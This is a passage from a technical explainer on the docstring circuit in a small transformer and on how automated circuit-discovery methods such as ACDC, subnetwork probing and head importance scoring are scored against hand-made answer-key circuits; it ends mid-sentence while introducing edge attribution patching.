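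Head patching pointed to heads 3.0 and 3.6, which Heimersheim and Janiak call argument mover heads. Their attention patterns are consistent with this result. From the last `param`, both heads attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to `files` as to the others. A preference of only two to one is consistent with the small logit difference. Head 2.3 also writes a little useful information to the last `param`, but it attends to all the names in the definition without favouring the right one.

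The random def corruption shows how the model identifies `files` as the next argument. Replacing `size` has a large effect, while replacing `load` has only a small one. The position where the information about `size` matters changes from layer to layer. Before layer 1, it is `size` itself. After layer 1, it is mainly the comma that follows `size`, although the position of `size` still has some effect. After layer 2, it is `files`, and after layer 3, it is the last `param`. The position of `size` almost certainly still holds information about the word, but the later layers no longer use it for this task.

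Two heads account for these steps. Head 1.4 attends strongly to `size` and writes to the comma, then head 2.0 attends strongly to the comma and writes to `files`. Both resemble the previous-token head in the induction circuit, but they spread their attention over the last few tokens, sometimes including the current one. Heimersheim and Janiak therefore call them fuzzy previous token heads. The information moves in two steps because a comma stands between one argument and the next.

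This experiment also showed that head 2.2 harms the model's prediction, since patching it with corrupted activations improved the result. When the researchers removed heads 2.2 and 0.0 from the full model, its accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. The IOI circuit also has heads that make the right answer less likely. Heimersheim and Janiak left the explanation of head 2.2 to future work.

In the random doc experiment, replacing `load` has no effect. The word `size` matters at its own position in the docstring until layer 1, and after that only at the last `param`. Head 1.4 is again responsible, this time acting as an induction head. At the last `param`, it attends to `size` because `size` came right after an earlier `param`.

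The effect of this experiment is further evidence against pure line counting, because a model that only counted lines would give the same answer whichever names the docstring contained.

The table shows where each piece of information matters as the prompt passes through the model.

| Stage | Identity of `files` | `size` in the definition | `size` in the docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | `files` | `size` | `size` |
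| After layer 0 | `files` | `size` | `size` |
| After layer 1 | `files` | the comma after `size`, and partly `size` | last `param` |
| After layer 2 | `files` | `files` | last `param` |
| After layer 3 | last `param` | last `param` | last `param` |

Head 1.4 relies on a previous-token head for induction. None of the three corruptions can reveal this previous-token head, because its output depends on the word `param`, which is the same in every prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak therefore ran a quick extra experiment, replacing the second `param`, and looked through the attention patterns of layer 0. Head 0.2 was important and had the right pattern, but they are less confident about it than about the other heads on the route.

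In such experiments, a careless choice of replacement word can change more than the information under study. At one point the researchers swapped `param` for `arg` and got confusing results, because the model treats `param` specially. Head 0.2, for instance, behaves differently on certain tokens. The model also handles `self` very differently from an ordinary argument name.

### The route through four layers

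In the example, the heads on the main route do the following:

| Layer | Head | Writes to | Attends to | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | `size` in the docstring | the `param` before it | comes after `param` |
| 1 | 1.4 | last `param` | `size` in the docstring | the latest name was `size` |
| 1 | 1.4 | comma after `size` in the definition | `size` in the definition | comes after `size` |
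| 2 | 2.0 | `files` in the definition | the comma before it | comes shortly after `size` |
| 3 | 3.0 and 3.6 | last `param` | `files` in the definition | the answer is `files` |

By the end of layer 1, the last `param` carries the name that the docstring described most recently. By the end of layer 2, `files` carries the name that precedes it in the definition. The other arguments presumably carry the names before them too, so `last` would carry `files`. In layer 3, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to the argument whose predecessor is the name stored at the last `param`, and copy that argument's name.

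At the last `param`, plain induction would wrongly predict `load` or `size`, the words that followed `param` earlier. The model uses induction only to identify the most recent argument, and then needs a second lookup to find the one after it.

The match in layer 3 can be written in the same way as the one in an induction head, with more steps on either side. Let $b$ be the vector that represents the word `size` after layer 0, and let $M_h = W_O^h W_V^h$ be what head $h$ does to the information it copies. If every head attended only to the position given in the table, the attention score of head 3.0 from the last `param` to `files` would contain the term

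$$(M_{1.4}\, b)^T \; W_Q^T W_K \; (M_{2.0}\, M_{1.4}\, b)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to head 3.0. The factor on the left comes from `size` in the docstring and enters through the query. The factor on the right comes from `size` in the definition and enters through the key. For any other argument, a different word takes the place of $b$ on the right. The head can pick out `files` if the term is larger when both sides come from the same word.

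Heimersheim and Janiak inferred from the heads' behaviour which signals enter through the query, key and value, and did not test each connection separately. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the auto_circuit library, lists the same connections in machine-readable form. Head 1.4 feeds the queries of the two argument movers at the last `param`, head 2.0 feeds their keys at `files`, and their values come from the embedding of `files` and from head 0.5.

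The route requires at most three heads in sequence: either 0.2, 1.4 and an argument mover, or 1.4, 2.0 and an argument mover. The three-layer model's failure is therefore puzzling. A previous-token head can work from position alone, so there is no obvious reason a head in layer 0 couldn't do what 1.4 does in the definition.

It isn't known why the argument movers don't copy "market", which follows `size` and a colon in the docstring. If heads 1.4 and 2.0 did the same thing there as in the definition, "market" would also carry the information that it comes shortly after `size`, and the argument movers might copy it. The patching experiments can't show what prevents this, because "market" would be an equally bad answer on the original and the corrupted prompts. Head 1.4 might respond to some sign that a token is inside a function definition, but no one has tested this.

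### Finding the most recent line

Both `load` and `size` follow a `param` in the docstring. A simple induction head would attend to them equally, but head 1.4 attends much more to `size`, the more recent of the two.

Head 1.4 does not seem to rely much on the positional embedding, a vector that encodes a token's position in the text. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of `load` and `size` before they reached the head, its attention hardly changed. They also tried swapping the embeddings of the entire lines, and allowing for positional information that might leak through the heads of layer 0, with similar results.

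The information comes from the causal mask instead. This is the rule that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Head 0.4 gives roughly the same attention scores wherever it is in the text, and the largest share of its attention goes to the marker that opens the text. Suppose the score for that marker exceeds all the others by a constant $c$. At position $i$, the softmax then gives the marker a weight of

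$$A_{i1} = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + (i - 1)}$$

This weight falls as $i$ grows because more positions share the total. If $e^c$ were 50, for example, the weight would be 0.56 at position 40 and 0.52 at position 47. The output of head 0.4 therefore varies with the distance from the start of the text, and a later head can use it to tell which of two tokens comes first.

To test this, the researchers swapped the attention pattern of head 0.4 at `load` with its pattern at `size`. This reversed head 1.4's preference, so it attended more to `load`. This is good evidence because the swap changed the position signal from one head and left the words in place. Like head 0.2, head 0.4 does not show up in the three main patching experiments, because its output depends on position, which none of the corruptions changes.

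### Heads in a supporting role

Head 0.5 appeared in most of the patching results, although it moves hardly any information between positions. It is a duplicate token head, which attends to the current token and to earlier copies of it. Like similar heads in layer 0 of the induction model, it mostly adds a transformed version of the current token.

Heimersheim and Janiak confirmed this by forcing head 0.5 to attend only to its own position throughout the prompt, which reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1. About 74% of that drop came from the head's attention at `size` in the docstring, which affects the key input of head 1.4. The drop largely disappeared when they ablated the heads outside the circuit.

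But the model relies on head 0.5. Patching its output at `size` or `files` changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the full model's average. The later heads evidently use the transformed copy as well as the original embedding. A method that checks only direct connections from the embedding to later heads would miss part of this signal.

Head 1.2 is also a duplicate token head, with a smaller and more indirect effect. At a name in the docstring, it divides its attention between that name, the same name in the definition and the marker at the start of the text. A name in the definition has no earlier copy, so the marker gets a larger share of the attention there. When the researchers varied the head's attention, only the share on the marker affected the prediction.

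To find out which later heads use this signal, Heimersheim and Janiak measured how much a later head's output changes when it receives an earlier head's corrupted output instead of the original. They found that head 1.2 influences heads 3.0 and 3.6, the argument movers. These heads attend mostly to names in the definition but also somewhat to `size` in the docstring, and how much they attend to `size` depends on head 1.2. Heimersheim and Janiak conclude that head 1.2 makes the argument movers attend less to the docstring, so that they copy the wrong answer `size` less often.

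The explanation is plausible, but the effect is small. Patching head 1.2 changed the logit difference by −0.12 at the names in the docstring, by +0.05 at `load` and `size` in the definition, and by −0.20 at `files`.

A few other heads contribute without a clear role. Head 0.1 is a duplicate token head that behaves somewhat like 1.2. Head 1.0 seems to be another fuzzy previous token head, but it matters only when the researchers remove most of the rest of the model. The same is true of head 2.3. This leaves eight heads in the proposed circuit: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. On their own, they choose the right name less often than the full model.

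### The many jobs of head 1.4

Head 1.4 occurs twice on the route, as a fuzzy previous-token head at the comma and as an induction head at the last `param`. The patching results alone don't show that these are different behaviours, so Heimersheim and Janiak tested the head on short artificial prompts made of a special token, three random words and the same special token again. From the final token, a pure induction head would attend to the first random word, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the third.

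The head's behavior depended on the special token. It behaved like an induction head with `param` and with a new line followed by six spaces, which plays a similar role in another style of docstring. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. The pattern was similar with an equals sign, but the head attended less to the equals sign itself. With most other words, such as "lemon" or "oil", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which the researchers interpret as the head being inactive.

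The current token alone doesn't determine how the head behaves. When the researchers replaced the last of the three words between two commas with an equals sign, the head switched to induction at the second comma. They believe this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token just before the comma is a value rather than an argument name. The head probably receives some information about the wider context from layer 0.

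A follow-up in November 2023 examined the same head on ordinary text. The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, one per position. They assigned a row to a category if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern.

Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity and by rows that fitted none of the categories. Some rows mixed attention to recent tokens with induction. On new lines with an indentation of three or seven spaces, about 87% of the rows were unclassified, but in many of them the head seemed to consistently attend to an earlier new line with a bigger indentation.

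The researchers then tested whether the model depends on three of these behaviours. For each one, they wrote prompts that brought it out, then forced the head to attend only to the opening marker at the position where the behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Right token ranked first: intact | Ablated | Mean probability of right token: intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
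| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Doing the same at any other position had little effect. The model therefore relies on at least three behaviours of this head, one of which is not part of the docstring circuit. The prompts were designed to bring out these behaviours, so the figures don't measure how often the model relies on them in ordinary text.

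Heimersheim and Janiak's names for head 1.4 are accurate for docstring prompts but do not fully describe the head. The follow-up also warns that researchers often label heads after studying them on one narrow task. It suggests that the model uses one head for many purposes because this saves parameters, but it reports no meaningful progress on explaining how the head switches between them.

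## What exactly does each answer key contain?

In the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau credits ACDC's fame less to the algorithm than to the idea of evaluating such algorithms against ground-truth circuits. For docstrings, "ground truth" is too strong a term, and it covers at least two different objects. Heimersheim and Janiak proposed a set of eight heads and measured how well the model worked with the other heads disabled. Conmy and colleagues later turned the pair's description of how information moves through the model into a graph of 37 edges, which they used as the key for scoring ACDC. They did not make a key of this kind for induction.

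### Eight heads, or eleven

Heimersheim and Janiak's last experiment tested whether the heads in a circuit are sufficient to produce the behaviour. They replaced the outputs of all the other heads with resampled ones and measured how often the model still chose the right argument name. The last column of the table rescales this accuracy so that random guessing among six names is 0% and the full model is 100%.

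| Heads left intact | Right name chosen | Share of the full model's lead over chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 56% | 100% |
| The proposed eight | 42% | 64% |
| The eight and head 1.0 | 48% | 80% |
| The eight and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% | 105% |

Adding more heads to these eleven brought only small gains. Eleven heads can do slightly better than all 32 because some of the others, such as head 2.2, make the right answer less likely. The difference may also be noise. Heimersheim and Janiak used batches of 50 prompts, and if they did so here, 58% and 56% differ by one prompt.

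The docstring circuit consists of eight heads, although adding three more improves performance. The docstring paper describes the eight-head version as recovering "up to half" of the model's performance. Leaving out the other three makes sense if a circuit is supposed to be an explanation, because the paper has no clear account of what they do, but it means that the standard version lacks heads known to help.

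The test was lenient because it left every connection among the eight heads intact, at every position in the prompt. It supports the choice of heads but can't confirm, for example, that head 1.4 acts on the query of the argument movers rather than on their keys. Heimersheim and Janiak mention causal scrubbing as a way to check such details, but they used the coarser test. Miller and colleagues, who quote the 58% figure, report a very different result when they ablate edges instead of heads.

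### Thirty-seven edges

Heimersheim and Janiak also described which heads feed which, but they couldn't test these connections because they had no software for changing the signal on a single edge. Conmy and colleagues, who included Heimersheim, had such software and rebuilt the graph from the description. *Docstring official*, the documentation page from the AutoCircuit library, credits Heimersheim with the exact list of edges, so the answer key is one discoverer's own interpretation of the circuit.

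The list in the library has 24 edges, arranged here by the component that receives the signal:

| Receiving component | Into its query | Into its key | Into its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.5 | – | – | embedding |
| Head 1.2 | embedding, 0.5 | embedding, 0.5 | – |
| Head 1.4 | – | – | embedding, 0.5 |
| Head 2.0 | embedding, 0.5 | embedding, 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Heads 3.0 and 3.6, each | 1.4 | 1.2, 2.0 | embedding, 0.5 |

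The table accounts for 22 of the 24 edges, and the other two run from heads 3.0 and 3.6 to the output. Conmy and colleagues also count one internal link for each input that a head uses. The six heads here use 13 inputs in total, which brings the count to 37. The internal links follow automatically from the other edges, so only 24 of the 37 are separate claims about the model.

Two of the original eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, are missing from the graph. Head 1.4 also has no query or key input, so the graph doesn't explain where it attends. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 help head 1.4 find the most recent argument name, but their output depends on the word `param` and on position. Both omissions occur because the corrupted prompts in this benchmark change only the argument names, which leaves that output unchanged.

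Conmy and colleagues describe the two heads as "not actually relevant under the docstring distribution". This is true of the test, but the mechanism needs both heads. The answer key covers how the model passes on information about the names, but not how head 1.4 comes to attend to the right position. An algorithm that included the edge from head 0.2 to the key input of head 1.4 would therefore score lower, even though the model uses that edge. The reason for the omission isn't obvious to users of the answer key, and a comment in the AutoCircuit code reads "A0.2 not included for some reason".

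In their appendix, Conmy and colleagues give the size of the graph as 37 edges in several places and 39 in one. The list in the library supports 37. They also mention "8 main heads" but name only seven, leaving out head 1.2, which belongs to both the original eight and the 37-edge graph.

### A key that gets the answer wrong

Conmy and colleagues measured how closely each hand-made version reproduces the full model when resampled activations replace everything outside it.

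| Version | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 37-edge graph | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

On average, both versions of the circuit give a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. At a logit difference of −1.6, the strongest wrong name is about five times as probable as the right one (e^1.6 ≈ 5). For the eight heads, the ratio is just under two. This is compatible with their 42% accuracy in the original test, where a wrong name also scored highest on most prompts.

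The 37 edges can carry useful information even when the value is negative. The other 1,340 edges are still active during the test, and they carry signals from a prompt with different argument names. Those names count among the wrong answers, so the circuit has to outweigh a large part of the model that is promoting them. The right name also has to score higher than the best wrong candidate, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, count 13 wrong candidates per prompt in this benchmark. With so many, even random guessing would score below zero.

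A better baseline is an empty circuit, which uses the replacement values everywhere. Zhang and colleagues used this baseline and found that, under resampling, the eight heads recover about 77% of the distance to the full model's logit difference. If the same proportion held for Conmy and colleagues' figures, the empty circuit would score around −4.2, and the 37-edge graph would be a little over halfway from there to the full model. This estimate is rough because each group generated its own prompts.

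The 37 edges are better understood as a list of the strongest connections that people had identified than as a circuit in the strict sense, which is a subgraph that produces the behaviour by itself. An algorithm that searches for a faithful subgraph may need to include more edges than the key does, and each extra edge counts as an error. For example, any edge from head 1.0 counts as an error, although adding that head raised the original circuit's accuracy from 42% to 48%.

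Judged by KL divergence, the two keys for GPT-2 small are clearly more faithful to their model than the docstring key is to its own, although KL values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable. The IOI key has 1,041 edges and a KL divergence of 0.44. The Greater-Than key has 262 edges and a KL divergence of 0.078. The Greater-Than key puts 72 percentage points more probability on later years than on earlier ones, compared with 84 for the full model.

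Conmy and colleagues also had to make choices when translating those circuits into edges. For IOI, they connected every head in one functional group to every head in the groups it feeds. For Greater-Than, they left out many connections from early layers that would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit. The answer keys therefore partly reflect these choices, even where the underlying research is thorough.

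### Which version a paper or library uses

AutoCircuit provides a function for each version of the docstring circuit. The node-based function is meant to replicate the original sufficiency test. It takes the eleven best-performing heads and includes every edge that starts at one of them or at the embedding. In a graph with separate query, key and value inputs and no internal links, this gives 588 of the 1,281 edges, more than twenty times as many as the 24 edges described above, which the edge-based function returns.

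The node-based rule probably also explains Conmy and colleagues' figure of 464. It gives 441 edges for the original eight heads, and adding the heads' 24 internal links makes 465, one more than the published number. Most of these edges can't affect the prediction, because they end in heads outside the circuit, whose output is then overwritten. Only 126 edges, including the internal links, connect the embedding, the eight heads and the output to one another. Comparing an algorithm's edge count with 464 therefore makes the algorithm look more selective than it is.

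Both functions can also restrict the circuit to particular token positions, which Conmy and colleagues' graph cannot. In the edge-based version, this separates head 1.4's two roles. Its edge to head 2.0 applies at the comma in the definition, and its edges to the argument movers apply at the last `param`. The library's author worked out the positions from the original post, and Heimersheim briefly checked them and found them reasonable. Some are still guesses, according to comments in the code. The edge from the embedding to the key input of head 2.0 has no positions, because the comma it would apply to is the same in every prompt. The answer key therefore includes this edge only when positions are switched off.

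The positions in the node-based version look less reliable. The code lists head 1.4 only at the comma, but this head must also bring the latest argument name to the last `param`. It lists head 0.4 only at the last `param`, but the experiment that revealed this head's role changed its attention at `load` and `size`. Turning on positions in this function therefore gives a circuit that lacks an essential link.

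Later papers have used both the graph and the set of eight heads as answer keys. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) computes AUC against the eight heads, so it scores methods on finding heads rather than edges. It separately evaluates the eleven-head set, under the name "augmented circuit". Zhang and colleagues use the eight heads as their "manual reference".

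| Version | Contents | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heads | layer 0: heads 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5; layer 1: heads 1.2 and 1.4; layer 2: head 2.0; layer 3: heads 3.0 and 3.6 | original sufficiency test; *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*; Zhang and colleagues |
| Eleven heads | the eight and 0.1, 1.0, 2.3 | original sufficiency test; node-based function in *Docstring official* |
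| 37 edges | 24 connections among six heads, the embedding and the output; 13 internal links | Conmy and colleagues |
| 24 edges | the same connections without internal links | edge-based function in *Docstring official* |

The difference affects scores even when two papers classify heads. Conmy and colleagues also report results for nodes. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 count as right answers in the 2024 paper, but they count as wrong answers in Conmy and colleagues' node results if those nodes came from their 37-edge graph.

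### Induction without an edge-level key

Conmy and colleagues caption their list of tasks "Five behaviors for which we have an end-to-end circuit", followed by "plus Induction". The five are IOI, docstring, Greater-Than and the two compiled tracr programs. Only these five appear in their AUC results. No one had agreed on a set of edges for induction.

Conmy and colleagues compared the algorithms by the KL divergence and number of edges of the subgraphs they found. They took 40 sequences of 300 tokens from OpenWebText that contain repeated pairs, such as A, B and later A, B. They measured the KL divergence only where the model predicts the second B. Each run of an algorithm gives one subgraph, which is one point on a plot of divergence against number of edges. An algorithm does better than another if its subgraphs have lower divergence for the same number of edges.

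With this approach, errors in earlier research can't affect the result, but two subgraphs with quite different edges can occupy the same point on the plot. A good result shows that an algorithm found a small subgraph that imitates the model, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known mechanism. Conmy and colleagues call this an indirect measure of whether the algorithm has found the right subgraph. They point out that ACDC recovered the three known heads in two example runs, but this doesn't check the edges.

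Someone could write an edge-level key from the existing research, but they would first have to choose an account of induction. Counting internal links, the simple account comes to 20 edges and Redwood Research's refined hypotheses come to 110. If an algorithm returned exactly the larger set and the key contained the smaller one, the algorithm would produce 90 of the 285 possible false positives. The choice of account could easily affect scores more than any real difference between algorithms.

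One later paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), does evaluate a specific set of edges as "the induction circuit". It applies statistical tests to six circuits from the literature and counts induction among the four that people discovered manually. But according to its appendix, the circuit is the one Conmy and colleagues "discovered" using zero ablation, so it is the output of an automated search.

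The appendix gives this origin but lists neither the edges nor the search threshold, and ACDC returns a different subgraph at each threshold. Its result can also depend on the order in which it examines the edges, an effect Conmy and colleagues noticed only on the induction task. Anyone reusing the circuit would have to start from the code, blei-lab's *Circuitry*, which includes induction among its example tasks. According to a note there, the method of counting edges changed between the workshop and conference versions of the paper, so a circuit's reported size may depend on the version.

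The circuit's origin is a smaller problem for Shi and colleagues, because they test whether a given circuit has certain properties and do not use it to rank algorithms. Using it as an answer key would be circular, because ACDC would get credit for agreeing with its own earlier output, and a competing algorithm would lose points wherever it differed from ACDC, even if it was right.

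## How do automated methods score against these keys?

Conmy and colleagues used the 37-edge docstring key to compare ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to search for circuits. All three methods take prompts and corrupted versions of those prompts, and return a subgraph of the model.

### How ACDC removes edges

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. The user chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the algorithm then follows these steps:

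1. Take the output node first, then the heads in the last layer, and so on back to the first layer.
2. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the signal on the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, and keep all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

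If $G$ is the full graph, $H$ the graph as pruned so far and $H'$ the same graph without the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit. If removing an edge brings the predictions closer to the full model's, the left side is negative and the method removes the edge at any threshold.

Because each test starts from the graph as pruned so far, the result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose two heads supply the same answer and either is enough. Cutting off the first one tested barely changes the output, so ACDC removes it. The second is then the only source of the answer, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model where two heads feed an OR gate, which is on if either input is on, and ACDC found only one of the heads.

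Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty $\lambda$ that favours small circuits. Head importance scoring (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each component would change the output, and keeps the $k$ components with the highest estimates. In the OR gate test, SP found one of the two heads along with several unnecessary nodes, and HISP found neither head.

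### From thresholds to a ROC curve

Each threshold gives one circuit. To score it against the docstring key, Conmy and colleagues compute two rates:

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{\text{key edges in the circuit}}{37} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{other edges in the circuit}}{1340}$$

At a very high threshold, ACDC removes nearly everything, and the true-positive and false-positive rates are both close to zero. As the threshold falls, the circuit grows and both rates tend to rise. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds gives a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the AUC is the area under it. For SP, the researchers vary $\lambda$, and for HISP they vary $k$. They connect neighbouring points with steps rather than straight lines, so a method gets no credit for combinations of rates it didn't reach.

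The curve passes only through the best points, those where no other setting found more of the key with as few wrong edges. Identifying these points requires the key, which someone studying a new behaviour doesn't have when choosing a threshold. The AUC therefore probably overstates how well a method would work in practice if its results vary a lot between settings.

False-positive rates can also look better than they are, because so few of the model's edges belong to the key. Suppose a method finds all 37 key edges with a false-positive rate of 1%. One percent of 1,340 is about 13, so the circuit has 50 edges and 74% of them are correct. This share is the circuit's precision, and it falls quickly as the false-positive rate rises:

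| False-positive rate | Wrong edges | Precision if the whole key is found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 74% |
| 5% | 67 | 36% |
| 10% | 134 | 22% |

Even the 74% is a little high, because it counts the key's internal links. If we count only the 24 connections between components, the precision is 65%, assuming the 13 wrong edges are all such connections.

### The docstring scores

Conmy and colleagues report an AUC of 0.982 for ACDC, 0.937 for SP and 0.805 for HISP, using corrupted activations as replacements and KL divergence as the measure. One minus the AUC equals the false-positive rate at which a method first includes an edge in the key, averaged over the key's edges. On average, then, ACDC has included about 24 of the 1,340 edges outside the key by the time it includes a given edge in the key. SP has included about 84 and HISP about 261.

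The comparison is slightly unfair to SP and HISP, which choose nodes and then include every edge between them. If such a method chose exactly the nodes in the key, it would return 69 edges, 32 of them wrong, for a false-positive rate of 2.4%. A method that ranked the nodes perfectly would therefore still have an AUC of at least 0.976. This disadvantage is too small to explain SP's score and far too small to explain HISP's.

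Conmy and colleagues also scored the methods on nodes. ACDC still came first with 0.950, but SP was close behind at 0.928 and HISP rose to 0.881. The size of ACDC's lead on docstrings therefore depends partly on scoring edges rather than nodes.

ACDC scores much higher on the docstring task than on the two GPT-2 small tasks, and the way the docstring key was made may be part of the reason. ACDC uses the same corrupted prompts that led to heads 0.2 and 0.4 being left out of the key. At the position where head 0.2 matters, its signal is the same on the original and corrupted prompts, so cutting its edge to head 1.4 changes little or nothing and ACDC removes the edge. The model needs that edge, but the key omits it too, so the AUC doesn't count its removal as an error.

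### Three circuits that ACDC found

The AUC summarises many circuits, and Conmy and colleagues describe three of them in detail. Two came from runs that minimised KL divergence, and the third from a run that maximised the logit difference.

| Circuit | Threshold | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
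| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Answer key | – | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Full model | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |

The 34-edge circuit is very similar to the key. It contains five of the key's six heads (0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6), as well as head 1.0, which isn't in the key. It lacks head 1.2, which Heimersheim and Janiak described as playing a supporting role. The circuit reproduces the model about as badly as the key does.

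Missing even one minor head lowers the score noticeably. Head 1.2 accounts for eight of the key's 37 edges: four that enter it, two that leave it and two internal links. The 34-edge circuit omits this head, so it can contain at most 29 key edges, or 78% of the key, and at least five of its edges must count as wrong.

Both larger circuits include head 1.2. The 98-edge circuit has a positive logit difference, so on average it gives the right name a higher logit than any wrong one. It does better on both measures than the circuit Heimersheim and Janiak tested, which consists of eight heads with all their connections, and it has 79% fewer edges. But at least 61 of its edges are outside the key, so its precision is at most 38%. The 258-edge circuit is the closest of the three to the full model, but its precision is at most 14%.

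On the docstring task, the circuits that perform best also have the most errors when compared with the key. A researcher who chose the threshold by precision would get a circuit that usually scores a wrong name above the correct one.

### When an error is a gap in the key

Some of the findings scored as errors are correct. The clearest case is head 1.0, whose edges count as errors under the key even though adding the head had already improved the original circuit. Conmy and colleagues point out that ACDC showed for the first time where the head belongs in the circuit.

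The edge from head 0.5 to the key input of head 1.4 is less clear. The answer key omits it, although Heimersheim and Janiak had measured a small effect through it. Whether such an edge belongs in a circuit depends on the minimum effect size required, which the answer key doesn't specify.

The key contains only parts that help the model choose the right name, so it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. A method that minimises KL divergence should include a harmful head such as 2.2, because it is meant to reproduce everything the model does, including its mistakes. But Conmy and colleagues found that such heads are easy to miss. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ACDC included them only at very small thresholds.

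The extra edges are not necessarily all gaps in the key. The 98-edge run maximised the logit difference, an objective that rewards keeping any edge that favours the right name, whether or not the edge is part of the mechanism. Together, the edges outside the key matter, since the logit difference is 0.32 with them and −1.6 for the key alone, but this doesn't show which of them matter individually. Finding out would require ablating each one separately on new prompts, preferably with a different corruption from the one used in the search.

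### Two jobs for one head

Even a perfect score on the 37 edges wouldn't mean that a method had recovered the mechanism, because head 1.4 has two functions. Head 2.0 uses its output at the comma, and heads 3.0 and 3.6 use its output at the last `param`.

In the graph that Conmy and colleagues used, head 1.4 has a single output for the whole prompt. Its edges to head 2.0 and to the argument movers start at the same node, so the graph looks the same as if the head sent one signal to all three. On the input side, a single edge from the embedding to the value input of head 1.4 likewise represents both the `size` in the definition and the `size` in the docstring.

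ACDC can't separate the two jobs by testing edges either, because it cuts each edge at every position at once. A finer graph would have one node for head 1.4 at the comma and another at the last `param`, so ACDC could keep or remove each connection separately. Conmy and colleagues used this kind of graph to study how a model predicts gendered pronouns, where the prompts were short. They kept the number of nodes manageable by grouping the positions they weren't interested in.

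### Induction, scored without a key

Conmy and colleagues compared induction circuits by size and KL divergence. ACDC had what they call a slight advantage over SP and HISP, whether activations were replaced with zeros or with corrupted activations. With zeros, ACDC found every circuit of more than about 20 edges that no other circuit beat on both size and divergence. The results were similar when they measured induction loss instead of KL divergence.

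Twenty edges is also the size of the simplest account of induction with two induction heads, counting internal links. A smaller circuit cannot contain the whole mechanism, so below twenty edges the comparison measures which method finds the most useful part of it. ACDC's advantage appears at sizes large enough to hold the whole mechanism.

At a threshold of 0.5623, ACDC found all three known heads (0.0, 1.5 and 1.6) with both kinds of replacement. The researchers chose these two runs as examples, so we can't use them to judge how often ACDC finds all three heads at other thresholds.

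ACDC's results depended on the order in which it visited the heads. In their other experiments, Conmy and colleagues had it visit each layer's heads from the highest-numbered to the lowest. On induction they got better results in the opposite direction, from 1.0 up to 1.7 and then from 0.0 up. A method's answer shouldn't depend on how the heads are numbered, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and changing them would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

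Conmy and colleagues don't explain the effect, but redundancy may be responsible, since heads 1.5 and 1.6 do similar work. When ACDC starts from head 1.7, it tests both while heads 1.0 to 1.4 are still intact and can partly make up for the loss. When it starts from head 1.0, it has already pruned most of the other heads by the time it reaches these two, so removing either does more damage.

The comparison favors ACDC because the researchers picked its better order after seeing the results, and SP and HISP have no equivalent setting. ACDC's advantage was slight, so the choice of order may account for some of it. On a new task, a researcher could try several orders and compare the circuits, but each order would need a full run.

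### The check with shuffled weights

To check whether the methods find circuits that don't exist, Conmy and colleagues also ran them on a copy of the induction model in which they had shuffled the query, key and value weights within each layer. This shuffling preserves properties such as the average size of the activations.

Only HISP and SP still partly reproduced the original model's predictions. Both did so when zeros replaced the missing parts, and SP also did so slightly when corrupted activations replaced them. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

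Some of that progress may come from removing noise that the shuffled model's heads add to the residual stream. Removing the noisiest heads could bring the predictions closer to the original model's without creating anything that looks like induction. The test is still useful because it shows how much the divergence can fall when there is no mechanism to find. A method's result on the intact model is impressive only if the divergence falls clearly more than that.

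### Faster methods, tested on docstrings

ACDC has to run the model about once for every edge, and again for every new threshold. Most later work has tried to reduce this cost. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge carries the signal $e$ on the original prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, and $L$ is the measure of performance, the estimate is

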